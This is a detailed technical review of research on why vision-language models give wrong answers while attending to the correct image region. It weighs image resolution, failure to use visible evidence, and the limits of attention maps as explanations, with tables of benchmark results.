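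An average attention ratio above 1 over all wrong answers does not measure how often the model attended to the right region. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, with a ratio of 4 in 20 of them and 0.75 in the other 80. The average is 1.4, although the model favoured the evidence region in only 20 cases. The average would be the same if the ratio were 1.4 in every case. A narrow confidence interval doesn't help, because it describes only how precisely the average is known.

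Neither of the two main studies reports the share of wrong answers in which the model attends to the right image region. Their averages show that attention is related to the evidence in at least some wrong answers, but the share could be anywhere from less than half to nearly all.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 on POPE-Adversarial, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In about 15 of them, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. This is one of the few rates for individual questions. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair.

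The 15% comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same percentage and the same chair example, so the two should probably be treated as one measurement. The criterion is also strict, because a map with one cluster on the chair and another on the table would fail it, even though its attention ratio could be well above 1. The 15% is therefore closer to a lower limit than an estimate of how often the model found the object.

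The same analysis found scattered attention in about 22% of correct answers. Most of these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, where the evidence isn't confined to a single region. Overall, how scattered the attention was had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct. A compact map therefore doesn't indicate a correct answer unless one also considers the type of question.

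### Measurements on single heads

Averaging over heads can hide a difference between right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical layer with 32 heads, one head locates the evidence. It gives the evidence 60% of its attention when the answer is right and 30% when it is wrong, while the other 31 heads always give it 5%. The layer averages are then 6.7% and 5.8%. The head that locates the evidence gives it twice as much attention when the answer is right, but the layer average is only about 16% higher, which could easily be described as "similarly strong".

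*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) makes the same objection to layer averages. It looks for heads with high attention to the image and low entropy in five models on 1,500 TextVQA questions. Like Kang and colleagues' selection method, this search uses no annotated regions, so it can't establish whether a head attended to the right region on a particular question.

Wang and colleagues used annotated evidence regions to rank the heads of Qwen3.5-4B by how strongly they attended to the evidence on a separate set of questions, regardless of whether the answers were correct. They call the top heads localization heads, though they chose them using the annotated boxes rather than the shape of the attention map. They then measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell inside the evidence region, which excludes attention to text and to sinks outside the image.

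Wang and colleagues tested this on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution pictures. At the end of the question, before the model started reasoning, these heads' attention was concentrated on the evidence far more often when the model went on to answer correctly. They also tested six models that answer directly, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all 12, attention to the evidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

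The head-level result conflicts with the finding that attention looks alike for right and wrong answers. It deserves more weight on that point because it comes from newer models and from heads chosen for the purpose, and its direction is the same in every setting. But attention could still have favoured the evidence in many of the errors, only less strongly than when the answer was right. Most likely, some errors begin with a failure to find the region and others happen despite finding it, in proportions that depend on the model and the questions.

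### Kinds of wrong answer

Researchers who sort answers only into right and wrong put very different mistakes in one group. Liu and colleagues illustrate three kinds, all with the model's attention on the evidence. The model may give a partly correct answer, like "ama" for "moma", refuse to answer although the evidence is in the picture, or state something that isn't there. In their example of the last kind, a model connects the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", and they attribute this to the two often appearing together in training text. Their comparison of attention for right and wrong answers doesn't separate the three kinds.

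The refusals are partly a product of the prompt, which instructed the models to reply that they could not answer if the image contained no relevant evidence. A model that refused might have found the right text but not been confident enough to use it. Without the instruction, it might have guessed, sometimes correctly.

Scoring can also mark correct answers as wrong. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as an exact match only if it was identical to the reference. *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers* (2022) includes an example in which an earlier kind of model located the object correctly and answered "airplane" where the reference was "aircraft". Exact matching would count this as a wrong answer with attention on the right region.

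*The Illusion of Grounding* sorts wrong answers into categories by what they match, such as a false claim in one of the documents. When the model received no document, the rules class the error as perceptual, so this label reflects how the question was posed and is not evidence that perception failed. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked the categories against human judgment.

The right place to look also depends on the question. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares the regions that LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian focus on. On counting questions, all three had difficulty locating the objects precisely, which may explain their wrong counts. Counting requires attention to every object, so an attention map can be mostly right and still miss an object that changes the answer. On questions about spatial relations or requiring reasoning,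 the models sometimes focused on the most relevant region and still answered wrongly.

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding. They conclude that models can locate the relevant answer regions but can't reason about them reliably, though they also list the allocation of attention among the causes of error. If the relevant region is the correct option itself, a model has to solve the puzzle before it can pick out that region, which makes looking in the right place harder to separate from answering correctly.

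Questions about absent objects have no correct image region. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture contains a chair and there is none, there is no box to draw, so no attention ratio can be computed. Attention to the space beside a table might be a sensible search for the chair, or the model might have mistaken something there for one. The line-counting task has the same problem, since a sixth of its pictures contain no crossing. Every question in Zhang and colleagues' filtered version of TextVQA has exactly one marked region, so their result doesn't apply to invented objects, which are one of the most common complaints about these models.

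## The view that the detail is too small to resolve

A model that attends to the right region and still answers wrongly may be unable to make out the detail there. The idea goes back to Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*. They suggested that BLIP-2 could find the right region but could not perceive small details, and they described the cause as still unknown. Two years later, in the paper with the "moma" example, Zhang and colleagues extended this to more models and argued that the models fail to perceive the detail rather than to find the region.

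Another of their examples is a photograph with a small white bird. When they asked BLIP-2 what type of bird it was, the model answered "white". As they cropped the image closer to the bird, the probability of "egret" rose. The question stayed the same, so the model had presumably not misunderstood the word "type".

Their argument has four steps:

1. Accuracy falls as the evidence region takes up less of the image.
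2. Small size causes the fall, because an enlarged crop of the region restores much of the accuracy.
3. The models attend to the region even when they answer wrongly, so finding it is not the problem.
4. The enlargement must therefore supply detail that the original image tokens lacked.

The claim about attention is based on averages, so it may hold for only some of the wrong answers. The other steps in the argument depend on how much detail about a small object reaches the model and on what cropping changes.

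### How much of a small object reaches the model

An object that covers 0.5% of LLaVA-1.5's 336-by-336-pixel input has about 564 pixels, roughly a 24-by-24 square. Each patch has 196 pixels, so the object fills about 2.9 patches, or fewer than three image tokens. In BLIP-2's smaller input, an object covering the same share is about 16 by 16 pixels and fills 1.3 patches.

Objects rarely line up with the grid, so a square of 24 by 24 pixels overlaps between four and nine patches, most of which also contain background. A word's shape matters too. If its box has the same area but is four times as wide as it is high, the word measures about 48 by 12 pixels in LLaVA-1.5's input.

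The original photograph usually contains more detail than the resized image. The average TextVQA image is about 954 by 818 pixels, so an object covering 0.5% of it takes up roughly 62 by 62 pixels. Resizing discards about six sevenths of those pixels before the encoder receives the image, and cropping from the original restores them.

Using more patches would also help, but it takes much more computation. Multiplying each side of the image by α multiplies the number of patches by α² and the number of pairs that attention compares by α⁴. Doubling the side in LLaVA-1.5 would give 2,304 patches and 16 times as many pairs.

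This arithmetic makes the resolution view plausible, but it doesn't show that three tokens are too few. Each token is a vector of thousands of numbers, and newer models can fit a lot of detail into one. Vohra and Xu (2026) tested this in *Know When to Zoom* with an "eye exam" in which models read random five-character codes printed at different sizes on a plain background. On a small image, the open model Qwen3.8-27B read half of the codes correctly when the letters were 5.4 pixels tall. Each of its tokens covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so the letters were about a sixth of the patch's height. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much detail a model can read, unless we also know how well its encoder uses each one.

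### Accuracy by size, with and without a crop

Zhang and colleagues grouped their 4,370 TextVQA questions by how much of the image the evidence region covers. The small group (under 0.5%) has 773 questions, the medium group (0.5% to 5%) has 2,411 and the large group (5% or more) has 1,186. They chose questions about text because a model can't easily guess a written word from the rest of the scene.

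They then repeated the test with a crop of the true region. They cut out the smallest square containing the hand-drawn box, resized it to the model's input size and supplied it with the whole picture. The word of 48 by 12 pixels would span the crop's full width of 336 pixels, and its box would cover 144 patches instead of about 3.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the picture alone and then with the crop added.

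| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Without the crop, all four open models do worse as the region gets smaller. The gap between the large and small groups is about 24 points for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which were not trained on TextVQA, and 11 to 12 points for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, which were. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, does best on the medium group, and its gap is 3 points.

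The crop helps most where the region is smallest. LLaVA-1.5 gains about 31 points on the small group and 6 on the large one, and BLIP-2 gains 44 and 9 on the same groups. This is the strongest evidence for the resolution view, because the model and the question stay the same.

But with the crop, four of the five models do better on the small group than on the large one, and Qwen-VL does about equally well on both. If size were the only difference between the groups, the crops should have brought them to about the same accuracy, so the groups must also differ in some other way.

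Questions about small regions may be easier apart from their size. For example, a small region may hold a single word, while a large one holds several lines of text. The first comparison would then understate the effect of size, because without a crop the models do worst on the questions that are otherwise easier. Alternatively, a crop may narrow down the answer more when the region is small. A tight square around one word leaves little else to read, whereas a square around a large region may still contain several candidate answers. The published accuracies are compatible with both explanations.

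The groups also depend on how the boxes were made. The 2023 paper used the same size limits but took its boxes from text-recognition software, choosing the piece of text most similar to the correct answer. That put 2,822 of 5,000 questions in the small group. The hand-drawn boxes evidently cover larger areas, so the text inside them can be much smaller than the box.

Cropping also helped less with the earlier boxes, raising BLIP-2 from 19.9% to 32.1% on the small group, a gain of 12 points rather than 44. Matching by similarity may sometimes have picked the wrong text, and the crop would then have shown the wrong part of the image.

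The 2023 paper also includes 109 questions about everyday photographs, most of which BLIP-2 had answered wrongly. Three annotators agreed that each question required small details. Cropping the images around hand-drawn boxes raised BLIP-2's score on these questions from 33.9% to 42.3%. The large gains on TextVQA may therefore be partly specific to reading text, where a few missing strokes can change the answer.

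### Separating size from what comes with it

Cropping enlarges the object, but it also isolates it from the rest of the picture and moves it to the centre, so the gain from cropping can't all be attributed to size. A later section covers experiments that separate the effect of enlarging the object from that of isolating it.

In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed some of these factors one at a time. They asked five open models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, to read black numbers on a white background.

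Zhang, Hu and colleagues varied the detail alone by shrinking the printed number and enlarging it again, which blurs it but keeps its size in the image. Accuracy rose steeply as the underlying font size went from 4 to 8 and then levelled off. The threshold was the same in all five models, and the researchers also found the numbers hard to read below it.

One experiment varied only the size of text by enlarging text at font size 8 up to 5.5 times, which adds no detail. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B read the larger versions better. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had extensive training in reading text, did well at every size, and LLaVA-1.5's performance changed relatively little.

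They also shifted a number gradually across the boundary between two patches, which changed how many tokens carried it but left its pixels the same. Most models read a three-digit number better when a vertical boundary cut through it than when it lay inside one patch. For LLaVA-1.5, a horizontal boundary helped too.

"Too small to resolve" can therefore mean that resizing destroys the detail before the encoder receives the image, or that the detail reaches the encoder but is squeezed into too few tokens. Shi, Gan and Jiang make the same distinction formally in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), showing that enlarging an already resized image adds no information about the objects in it, while a crop from the original can. If enlarging the resized image helps, as it did for three of the five models, the image already contained the information and the model had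 failed to extract it.

Lost pixels look like the more important cause for LLaVA-1.5, which gained little from enlargement alone. The word that covers 0.5% of its input is about 12 pixels high, which should be legible by the font-size threshold. A word of the same shape would be 8 pixels high at about 0.23% of the image. The small group therefore probably contains both readable and unreadable text, though clean print on white is easier to read than a sign in a photograph.

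The fifth of TextVQA questions with the smallest text also had more cluttered pictures, with an average of 14.9 other pieces of text, compared with 7.6 in the fifth with the largest text. In the experiment with printed numbers, adding as many as nine other numbers lowered accuracy. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no clear trend when they sorted the TextVQA questions by clutter instead of size, so clutter is unlikely to explain most of the size effect in TextVQA.

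Position strongly affected accuracy in some models. Qwen-VL-Chat read text almost perfectly in most places, but its accuracy was 58 points lower in its worst location than in its best. A crop always puts a small object near the middle, wherever it was in the original image.

### Models that take larger images

If models from 2023 failed because they shrank every picture to a small square, models that keep more of the original image should be less sensitive to object size. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL scale the number of tokens with the size of the image. Each Qwen3-VL token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 62-by-62-pixel object in an unresized photograph fills about 3.8 tokens, compared with 2.9 in LLaVA-1.5. The object gets only slightly more tokens, but they are computed from nearly seven times as many pixels.

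According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the InternVL3.5 models instead resize the picture to fit a grid of at most 12 tiles, each 448 pixels square and encoded as 256 tokens. The grid depends mainly on the picture's proportions. When the researchers increased the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of the questions.

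The older evidence on native resolution is mixed. *CIVET* (2025) tested several open models on controlled images and found that small objects lowered accuracy in most cases for all of them, including Qwen2-VL. Enlarging the images from 672 to 1,344 pixels a side helped only Qwen2-VL, which encodes the whole picture without resizing it. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reduced the resolution of entire pictures. Of the three models compared, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the most, falling to 8.7% at 64 by 64 pixels. A native-resolution model turns a smaller picture into fewer tokens, so the test removed both detail and tokens.

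Zhao, Dang and colleagues measured the benefit of extra tokens more systematically, with 26 models on four sets of questions about high-resolution images. They fitted the error rate as

error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of image tokens and e is the error that remains however large both become. For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17. Doubling the number of tokens therefore removes only about 11% of the last term, and ten times as many tokens remove about 32%. For InternVL, the number of tokens hardly varied, so most of the fits gave no usable estimate of β.

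The fits for reading text mostly had an e close to zero, as expected under the resolution view. But in 31% of the pairings of a question with a model series, average accuracy stayed below 20% across all model and image sizes. This was more common for reasoning questions (42%) than for perception questions (27%). The analysis doesn't sort questions by object size, and extra tokens might help a model find an object as well as perceive it.

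Shi and colleagues measured size directly, as the number of tokens that one side of an object spans:

S = m·s/t

Here m is the object's side length in the original picture, s is the scale at which the picture reaches the model, and t is the side length of one token in pixels. Shi and colleagues asked models to mark every instance of a symbol. On architectural drawings, Qwen3-VL found 37% of the symbols when it received the whole sheet, and 56% when they cut the sheet into overlapping views in which each symbol spanned at least 1.5 tokens.

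Each view also contained fewer symbols, which helps by itself. With S held constant on artificial images, Qwen3-VL found every target when there were 2 symbols but only 22% of targets when there were 96. A cleaner test used Gemini 3.8, a closed model that lets users change the number of tokens without changing the pixels. It found 44%, 54% and 71% of targets 8 pixels wide as the number of tokens rose.

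Better models need fewer tokens per object. Gemini 4 reached 90% recall and precision at an S of 0.29, compared with 0.76 for Gemini 3.8, although the two receive about the same number of tokens per image. Object size still affects performance, but the difficulty now begins at smaller sizes. However, the task in these tests is to find the object, so a model may fail because it did not locate the object rather than because it could not perceive it.

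Vohra and Xu made location easy by drawing a thick red ring around each code. They placed the codes on four backgrounds and measured how tall the letters had to be for the model to read half of the codes. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B:

| Width of the background in pixels | Letter height needed in pixels | Image shrunk before the model receives it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.4 | No |
| 2,048 | 6.2 | No |
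| 4,096 | 9.0 | No |
| 8,000 | 15.1 | Yes |

On the largest background, shrinking removes detail, as the resolution view predicts. But the letters also had to be two thirds taller on the 4,096-pixel background than on the 1,024-pixel one, even though the model received both at full size. A letter of a given height has the same pixels in both images and covers the same fraction of a token. The larger image has 16 times as many tokens, nearly all of them blank.

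Photographs gave a similar result. Two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the full-size picture for 304 of 601 questions about small objects. Adding as many as nine tiles cut from the same picture still raised their accuracy on those 304 questions, by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the other 297 questions, where the service had shrunk the picture, both models gained about 17 points. Lost pixels probably account for much of the difference between Sonnet's two gains, but they can't explain the gains on full-size pictures.

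In those cases, the detail was in the model's input, but the model still did not use it well. The encoder may represent small letters less clearly when thousands of other patches surround them, in which case it would fail to resolve them even at full resolution. Or the image tokens may contain the letters, but the language model fails to turn them into the answer.

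## The view that the evidence is seen but not used

On the readout view, the image tokens contain the detail needed for the answer, but the language model fails to use it. Liu and colleagues argue for this view because attention in deeper layers favours the evidence region even when the answer is wrong. They reason that if the model has already found the evidence, something later must be keeping it out of the answer. They tested this by highlighting the region, which should correct some errors if they are right, even though it makes the image no sharper.

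### Two proposed causes

The first cause Liu and colleagues propose is that a language model learns from text which words tend to go together, and a familiar combination may outweigh what the image tokens contribute. They cite earlier findings that vision-language models often follow text over a picture that contradicts it, and that these models rely less on the picture as an answer gets longer. Pairing a large language model with a relatively small vision encoder may make this worse.

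Their example is the earlier answer that linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", the small plug that connects a wireless mouse to a computer. They think the model followed a familiar pairing of words despite what the picture showed.

The second cause is poor use of context. Language models sometimes answer wrongly even when the retrieved documents they are given contain the answer, and irrelevant material makes this more common. An image can be thought of as another such document. Emphasizing the relevant passage helps with text, which gave Liu and colleagues the idea of highlighting part of the image.

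Liu and colleagues take both causes from earlier literature and test neither. The Logitech case is a single answer, and they say only that the association likely comes from training text. One could check this by asking the same question with the picture removed, or with a different brand name edited in. If the model still mentioned a nano receiver, habit would be a good explanation.

The two causes should also produce different errors. Language habits should lead to answers typical for the question, whatever the image contains. Poor use of context should lead to more errors on cluttered images, including answers copied from the wrong part of the image.

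### How the highlighting works

The method needs annotated evidence once per model, to choose the layers. After that, it uses only the model's attention:

1. Rank the layers by how well their attention matches the annotated evidence, as described earlier, and keep the top 10%.
2. Run the model on the new picture and question up to the first answer token, and average the attention of the chosen layers for each patch.
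3. Remove isolated peaks. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every one of its neighbours, replace its score with the neighbours' average.
4. Smooth the scores with a blur, so that the mask has no hard edges.
5. Darken the picture where the scores are low.
6. Ask the question again with the darkened picture.

With m for the smoothed score of a place in the picture, from 0 to 1, the fifth step is

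new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5m) × old pixel

A pixel with a brightness of 200 keeps that value if m is 1, drops to 180 if m is 0.8 and drops to 100 if m is 0. The background therefore stays visible at half its brightness. When Liu and colleagues darkened it much further, accuracy fell because too much context was lost.

The third step removes an attention sink that occupies a single patch. It would not remove two neighbouring sinks, because neither is ten times as high as the other. The step could also remove real evidence if the relevant word fits in one patch.

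### Results on eight models

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the datasets TextVQA, DocVQA (scanned documents), SROIE (receipts) and InfoVQA (infographics). The table gives exact-match scores in percent, averaged over the four datasets. In the "Instruction only" column, the model received the original picture and a prompt to focus on the most relevant visual evidence.

| Model | Source of the mask | Original picture | Instruction only | Highlighted picture |
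|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 50.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4 | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3 | 69.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 56.6 | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 69.3 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 78.8 | 82.9 |

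Highlighting raised the score of every model, by 5.67 points on average. The instruction alone added about 0.1 points.

The improvement from highlighting favours the view that the model sees the evidence but does not use it. Highlighting darkens the rest of the picture but leaves the evidence the same size, filling the same number of image tokens. If resizing had removed the detail needed to answer, highlighting could not restore it.

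The comparison also included a method that leaves the picture unchanged, taken from *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024). The model first writes a description of the picture, including any visible text, and then answers with the description added to the prompt. This raised exact match by about 3.6 points on average. If the model transcribed a word correctly, it could read that word in the original picture, unless it guessed. The method gives in some ways cleaner evidence for the readout view than highlighting does, though the gain is smaller.

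### Other explanations for the gain

For four of the eight models, the mask came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 used too much memory. The gains of these four models can't show that their own attention had found the evidence. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which gained the most, used a mask from a model that scored almost twice as high. However, the result doesn't depend on these four, because the models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average.

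The prompt is a more serious problem. With the highlighted picture, the models received the instruction "Only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region". This could improve the score by itself in tasks where the answer is usually printed in the picture, by discouraging paraphrases and answers from memory. The instruction-only comparison didn't include this sentence. A proper control would combine the sentence with the original picture.

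The scores for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA suggest that the wording of answers did change. Exact match rose from 48.4% to 75.3%, by far the largest gain in any pairing of a model with a dataset. Token F1, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share, rose from 27.8% to 69.4%. Even the instruction-only prompt raised token F1 to 44.0%, although exact match fell slightly. The average exact-match gain over the other 31 pairings is about 5 points.

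For four of the eight models, average token F1 is lower than exact match even with the original picture. This should not happen, because an answer identical to the reference gets full marks on both measures. The exact-match scoring was probably more lenient than the definition Liu and colleagues give, and may have accepted answers that contained the reference among other words.

The scores with and without highlighting may also come from different numbers of questions. All 32 scores on the original pictures are multiples of 1/128, which is consistent with 128 questions per dataset, but the scores with highlighting are not. The instruction-only scores don't fit that pattern either, but their average is almost the same as that for the original pictures, so a different set of questions is unlikely to explain the gain from highlighting. However, if the sets were this small, a difference of a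 few points on one dataset could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the mask itself matters. Choosing the layers without the ranking step lowered exact match by 2.4 points, and leaving out the smoothing lowered it by 5.1 points. The first drop suggests that a better-placed highlight helps more, but the second may only mean that a blocky mask makes the text harder to read.

Even if the mask produces most of the gain, the reason could have little to do with language habits. Darkening weakens distractors, such as other prices on a receipt, so the model is less likely to answer with one of them. That would fit the second proposed cause, poor use of context.

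Darkening also happens before the vision encoder processes the picture. The encoder combines information across patches, so a darker background could give the evidence patches clearer vectors. The highlighting would then have improved perception, even though it added no pixels. To rule this out, researchers would have to leave the encoder's output unchanged and intervene inside the language model.

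All four datasets require reading text, and many of the errors may involve print the models can barely read. On the resolution view, small print should cause errors on these tasks, and highlighting could help in borderline cases. The results also don't show whether highlighting helps with questions about colours, counts or spatial relations, where the darkened surroundings may be part of the evidence.

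### Highlighting compared with larger print

In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested highlighting on passages of text rendered as images, asking four open models questions about them. In the upper half of the layers, the models attended more to the evidence than to other text, whether they answered correctly or not. The difference between right and wrong answers was modest, and clearest in two of the models.

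They then compared ways of emphasizing parts of the page. The table gives exact match in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B on four sets of questions. For the rows about patches, they reprinted the words in eight patches at 1.5 times the original font size.

| Change to the page | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 29.2 | 36.7 | 61.4 |
| Highlighting by brightness | 47.2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 60.7 |
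| Highlighting by contrast | 47.2 | 30.9 | 36.4 | 59.9 |
| Larger print in random patches | 47.1 | 30.4 | 37.6 | 63.2 |
| Slightly larger print everywhere | 48.2 | 30.3 | 37.6 | 62.6 |
| Larger print in the most attended patches | 50.2 | 34.3 | 39.0 | 64.7 |

Highlighting made almost no difference on average, while enlarging the words that the model attended to most added 3.4 points. On eight multi-page tasks, highlighting by brightness changed token F1 by −2.3 to +4.1 points.

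Zeng and colleagues suggest that highlighting works poorly here because the model needs the surrounding text to stay readable. The small print may be another reason, since highlighting can't add detail if detail is already scarce. Their font size was 9 pixels, and a page needed only about a third as many image tokens as the same passage would need text tokens.

In another test, enlarging the annotated evidence in 1,000 HotpotQA questions raised the share of correct answers from 31.5% to 47.9%. The change corrected 219 of the 685 wrong answers, about a third, and made 55 of the 315 right ones wrong.

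Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models largely fail to use evidence they have already located. The experiment doesn't establish this, because larger letters contain more pixels and fill more image tokens, so the resolution view predicts the same improvement. The row with larger print everywhere doesn't distinguish between the two views either. That page had only about 9% more image tokens than the original, so its letters were only about 4% taller.

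The test with distractors supports the readout view better. When the page contained only the two paragraphs needed for the answer, Qwen3-VL-8B had a token F1 of 67.0%. Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs reduced this to 39.4%, and adding another 56 reduced it to 30.7%. The print appears to have stayed the same size, in which case smaller letters can't explain the loss. But the test didn't include the same paragraphs as ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty has anything to do with pictures. A language model may lose much of its accuracy with that many distractors even when it is given text.

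### Questions that mislead the model

Liu, Liang and colleagues looked for unused evidence without relying on attention maps. They wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The first question in each pair is directly about something in the picture, and the second includes a false assumption, a hypothetical change or an irrelevant detail. An invented example is a picture of a red bus with the questions "What colour is the bus?" and "Why has the green bus stopped?"

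A model counts as understanding the picture if it answers the first question correctly. The misleading rate is the share of those cases in which it answers the second question wrongly. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 18.5% for Llama 3.2 90B to 62.3% for VILA-1.5-13B. GPT-4o's rate was 19.5%.

These rates probably overstate how often models had the evidence and failed to use it. A model can answer a four-option question correctly by guessing, and the second question may depend on a detail that the first didn't test.

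Liu, Liang and colleagues suspected that training data was part of the cause, since most of it consists of simple questions about what is in the picture. They tested this by fine-tuning five models on new pairs of direct and misleading questions. The misleading rate fell by 2 to 17 points in all five. The models may partly have learned the format of the test, because the training questions had a similar structure. Still, this result is more direct evidence for a learned habit than the Logitech example.

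Drawing attention to the picture did much less. On these questions, LLaVA-1.6-7B, from the series also called LLaVA-NeXT, got both right in 47.1% of pairs. Writing a description first raised this by 0.8 points, and masking the regions that received little attention raised it by 0.5. A detailed written instruction lowered it by 3.8 points.

Pointing the model to the right image region seems to help little when the wording of a question causes the error. The gains that Liu and colleagues found on text-reading tasks are therefore more likely to come from fewer distractors or clearer vectors for the evidence than from overcoming language habits.

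### Evidence that does not change the decision

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the evidence the model extracts lacks something the decision requires. In a process failure, the extracted evidence is sufficient, but the answer doesn't follow from it.

Their main test uses questions such as "What color is the car?" about a picture with several cars of different colours. They count an answer as correct if the model lists the possibilities or asks which car is meant. They compared four conditions:

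- Default: the model receives the question and the picture.
- List first: the model must list the visible candidates before answering.
- Marks only: the picture has visual annotations, with no guidance on how to decide.
- Marks and procedure: the model receives the same annotations and must inspect the candidates, judge whether there is only one, and then decide.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses for ambiguous questions about COCO photographs.

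| Model | Default | List first | Marks only | Marks and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |

Marking the candidates changed little for the first four models, but adding the procedure corrected most of their errors. The models answered at least 99% of the questions that had only one candidate, so they weren't simply asking for clarification every time. In contrast, marks alone corrected most of Gemini's errors, so Dai and colleagues conclude that its difficulty lay more in access to the visual evidence.

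The "list first" column comes closest to showing that evidence was available and went unused. Even when instructed to list the candidates, the first four models gave a single answer in 49% to 85% of cases. These include any cases in which the model failed to detect one of the cars, so the rate at which detected evidence went unused could be lower.

Whether these answers are errors is also debatable. Someone who asks about "the car" implies that there is one main car, and a model that describes the most prominent one may be following an ordinary convention. The procedure tells the model to check for the same ambiguity that the scoring rewards it for noticing, so part of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The "moma" question, by contrast, had one correct answer, and the model got it wrong.

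Dai and colleagues infer what the models perceived from the text the models wrote, without examining attention or internal vectors. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) uses probes to look for the evidence inside the model, an approach covered in a later section.

A more general version of the procedure hardly helped on photographs of activities, such as assembling furniture or crossing a street. The model had to identify the current stage of the activity, for example whether a tool had already touched an object. Average accuracy over four kinds of activity was 40.3% without the procedure and 40.8% with it.

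Accuracy reached 73.4% when the prompt also identified the two stages the picture fell between and described how to tell them apart. That information came from human annotations, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had already extracted what they needed. When three of the models had to work out the pair of stages themselves, they did only slightly better than with the general procedure.

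One comparison points toward a failure of perception. On photographs of objects changing state, three models averaged 29.4% by default, 46.1% with the full procedure and 51.1% with only the part about visual evidence. The last two figures are too close to rank with 180 responses each. But the steps for reaching a decision added no measurable benefit, which is hard to explain if the models had the right evidence and merely failed to use it.

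## The view that attention shows where a model reads, not what it reads

Researchers who favour the resolution view and those who favour the readout view agree that the model often finds the right region, but they disagree about what goes wrong afterwards. On the content view, an attention map can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't show what the value vectors contain. A head that attends to the right region still copies little of use if the value vectors there contain little information relevant to the question.

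Finding the word on a sign takes much less detail than reading it. A patch's key only has to indicate that the patch contains lettering to attract attention, but reading the word also requires knowing which letters they are. A model that can barely make out small print could therefore attend to it reliably and still answer "ama" for "moma".

This argument counts mainly against the readout view, because Liu and colleagues rely on attention as a sign that the model had the evidence. It is compatible with the resolution view, since missing detail is one reason a value vector can be uninformative.

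### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument predates today's vision-language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models that used a single attention layer to combine the vectors of all the words in a passage. They reasoned that if attention explained the answers, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answers.

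Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard measure of importance was only about 0.37. One negative review got the same score whether most of the attention was on "waste" or on "was". Randomly shuffling that review's attention weights typically changed the score by 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The correlation rose to about 0.65 in simpler models that computed each word's vector without using its neighbours. In the main models, a recurrent network had already mixed information between words, so many words' vectors probably contained a trace of "waste". Image encoders also mix information between patches, but Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 most of the information about an object stays near its position, so the problem should be milder in that model.

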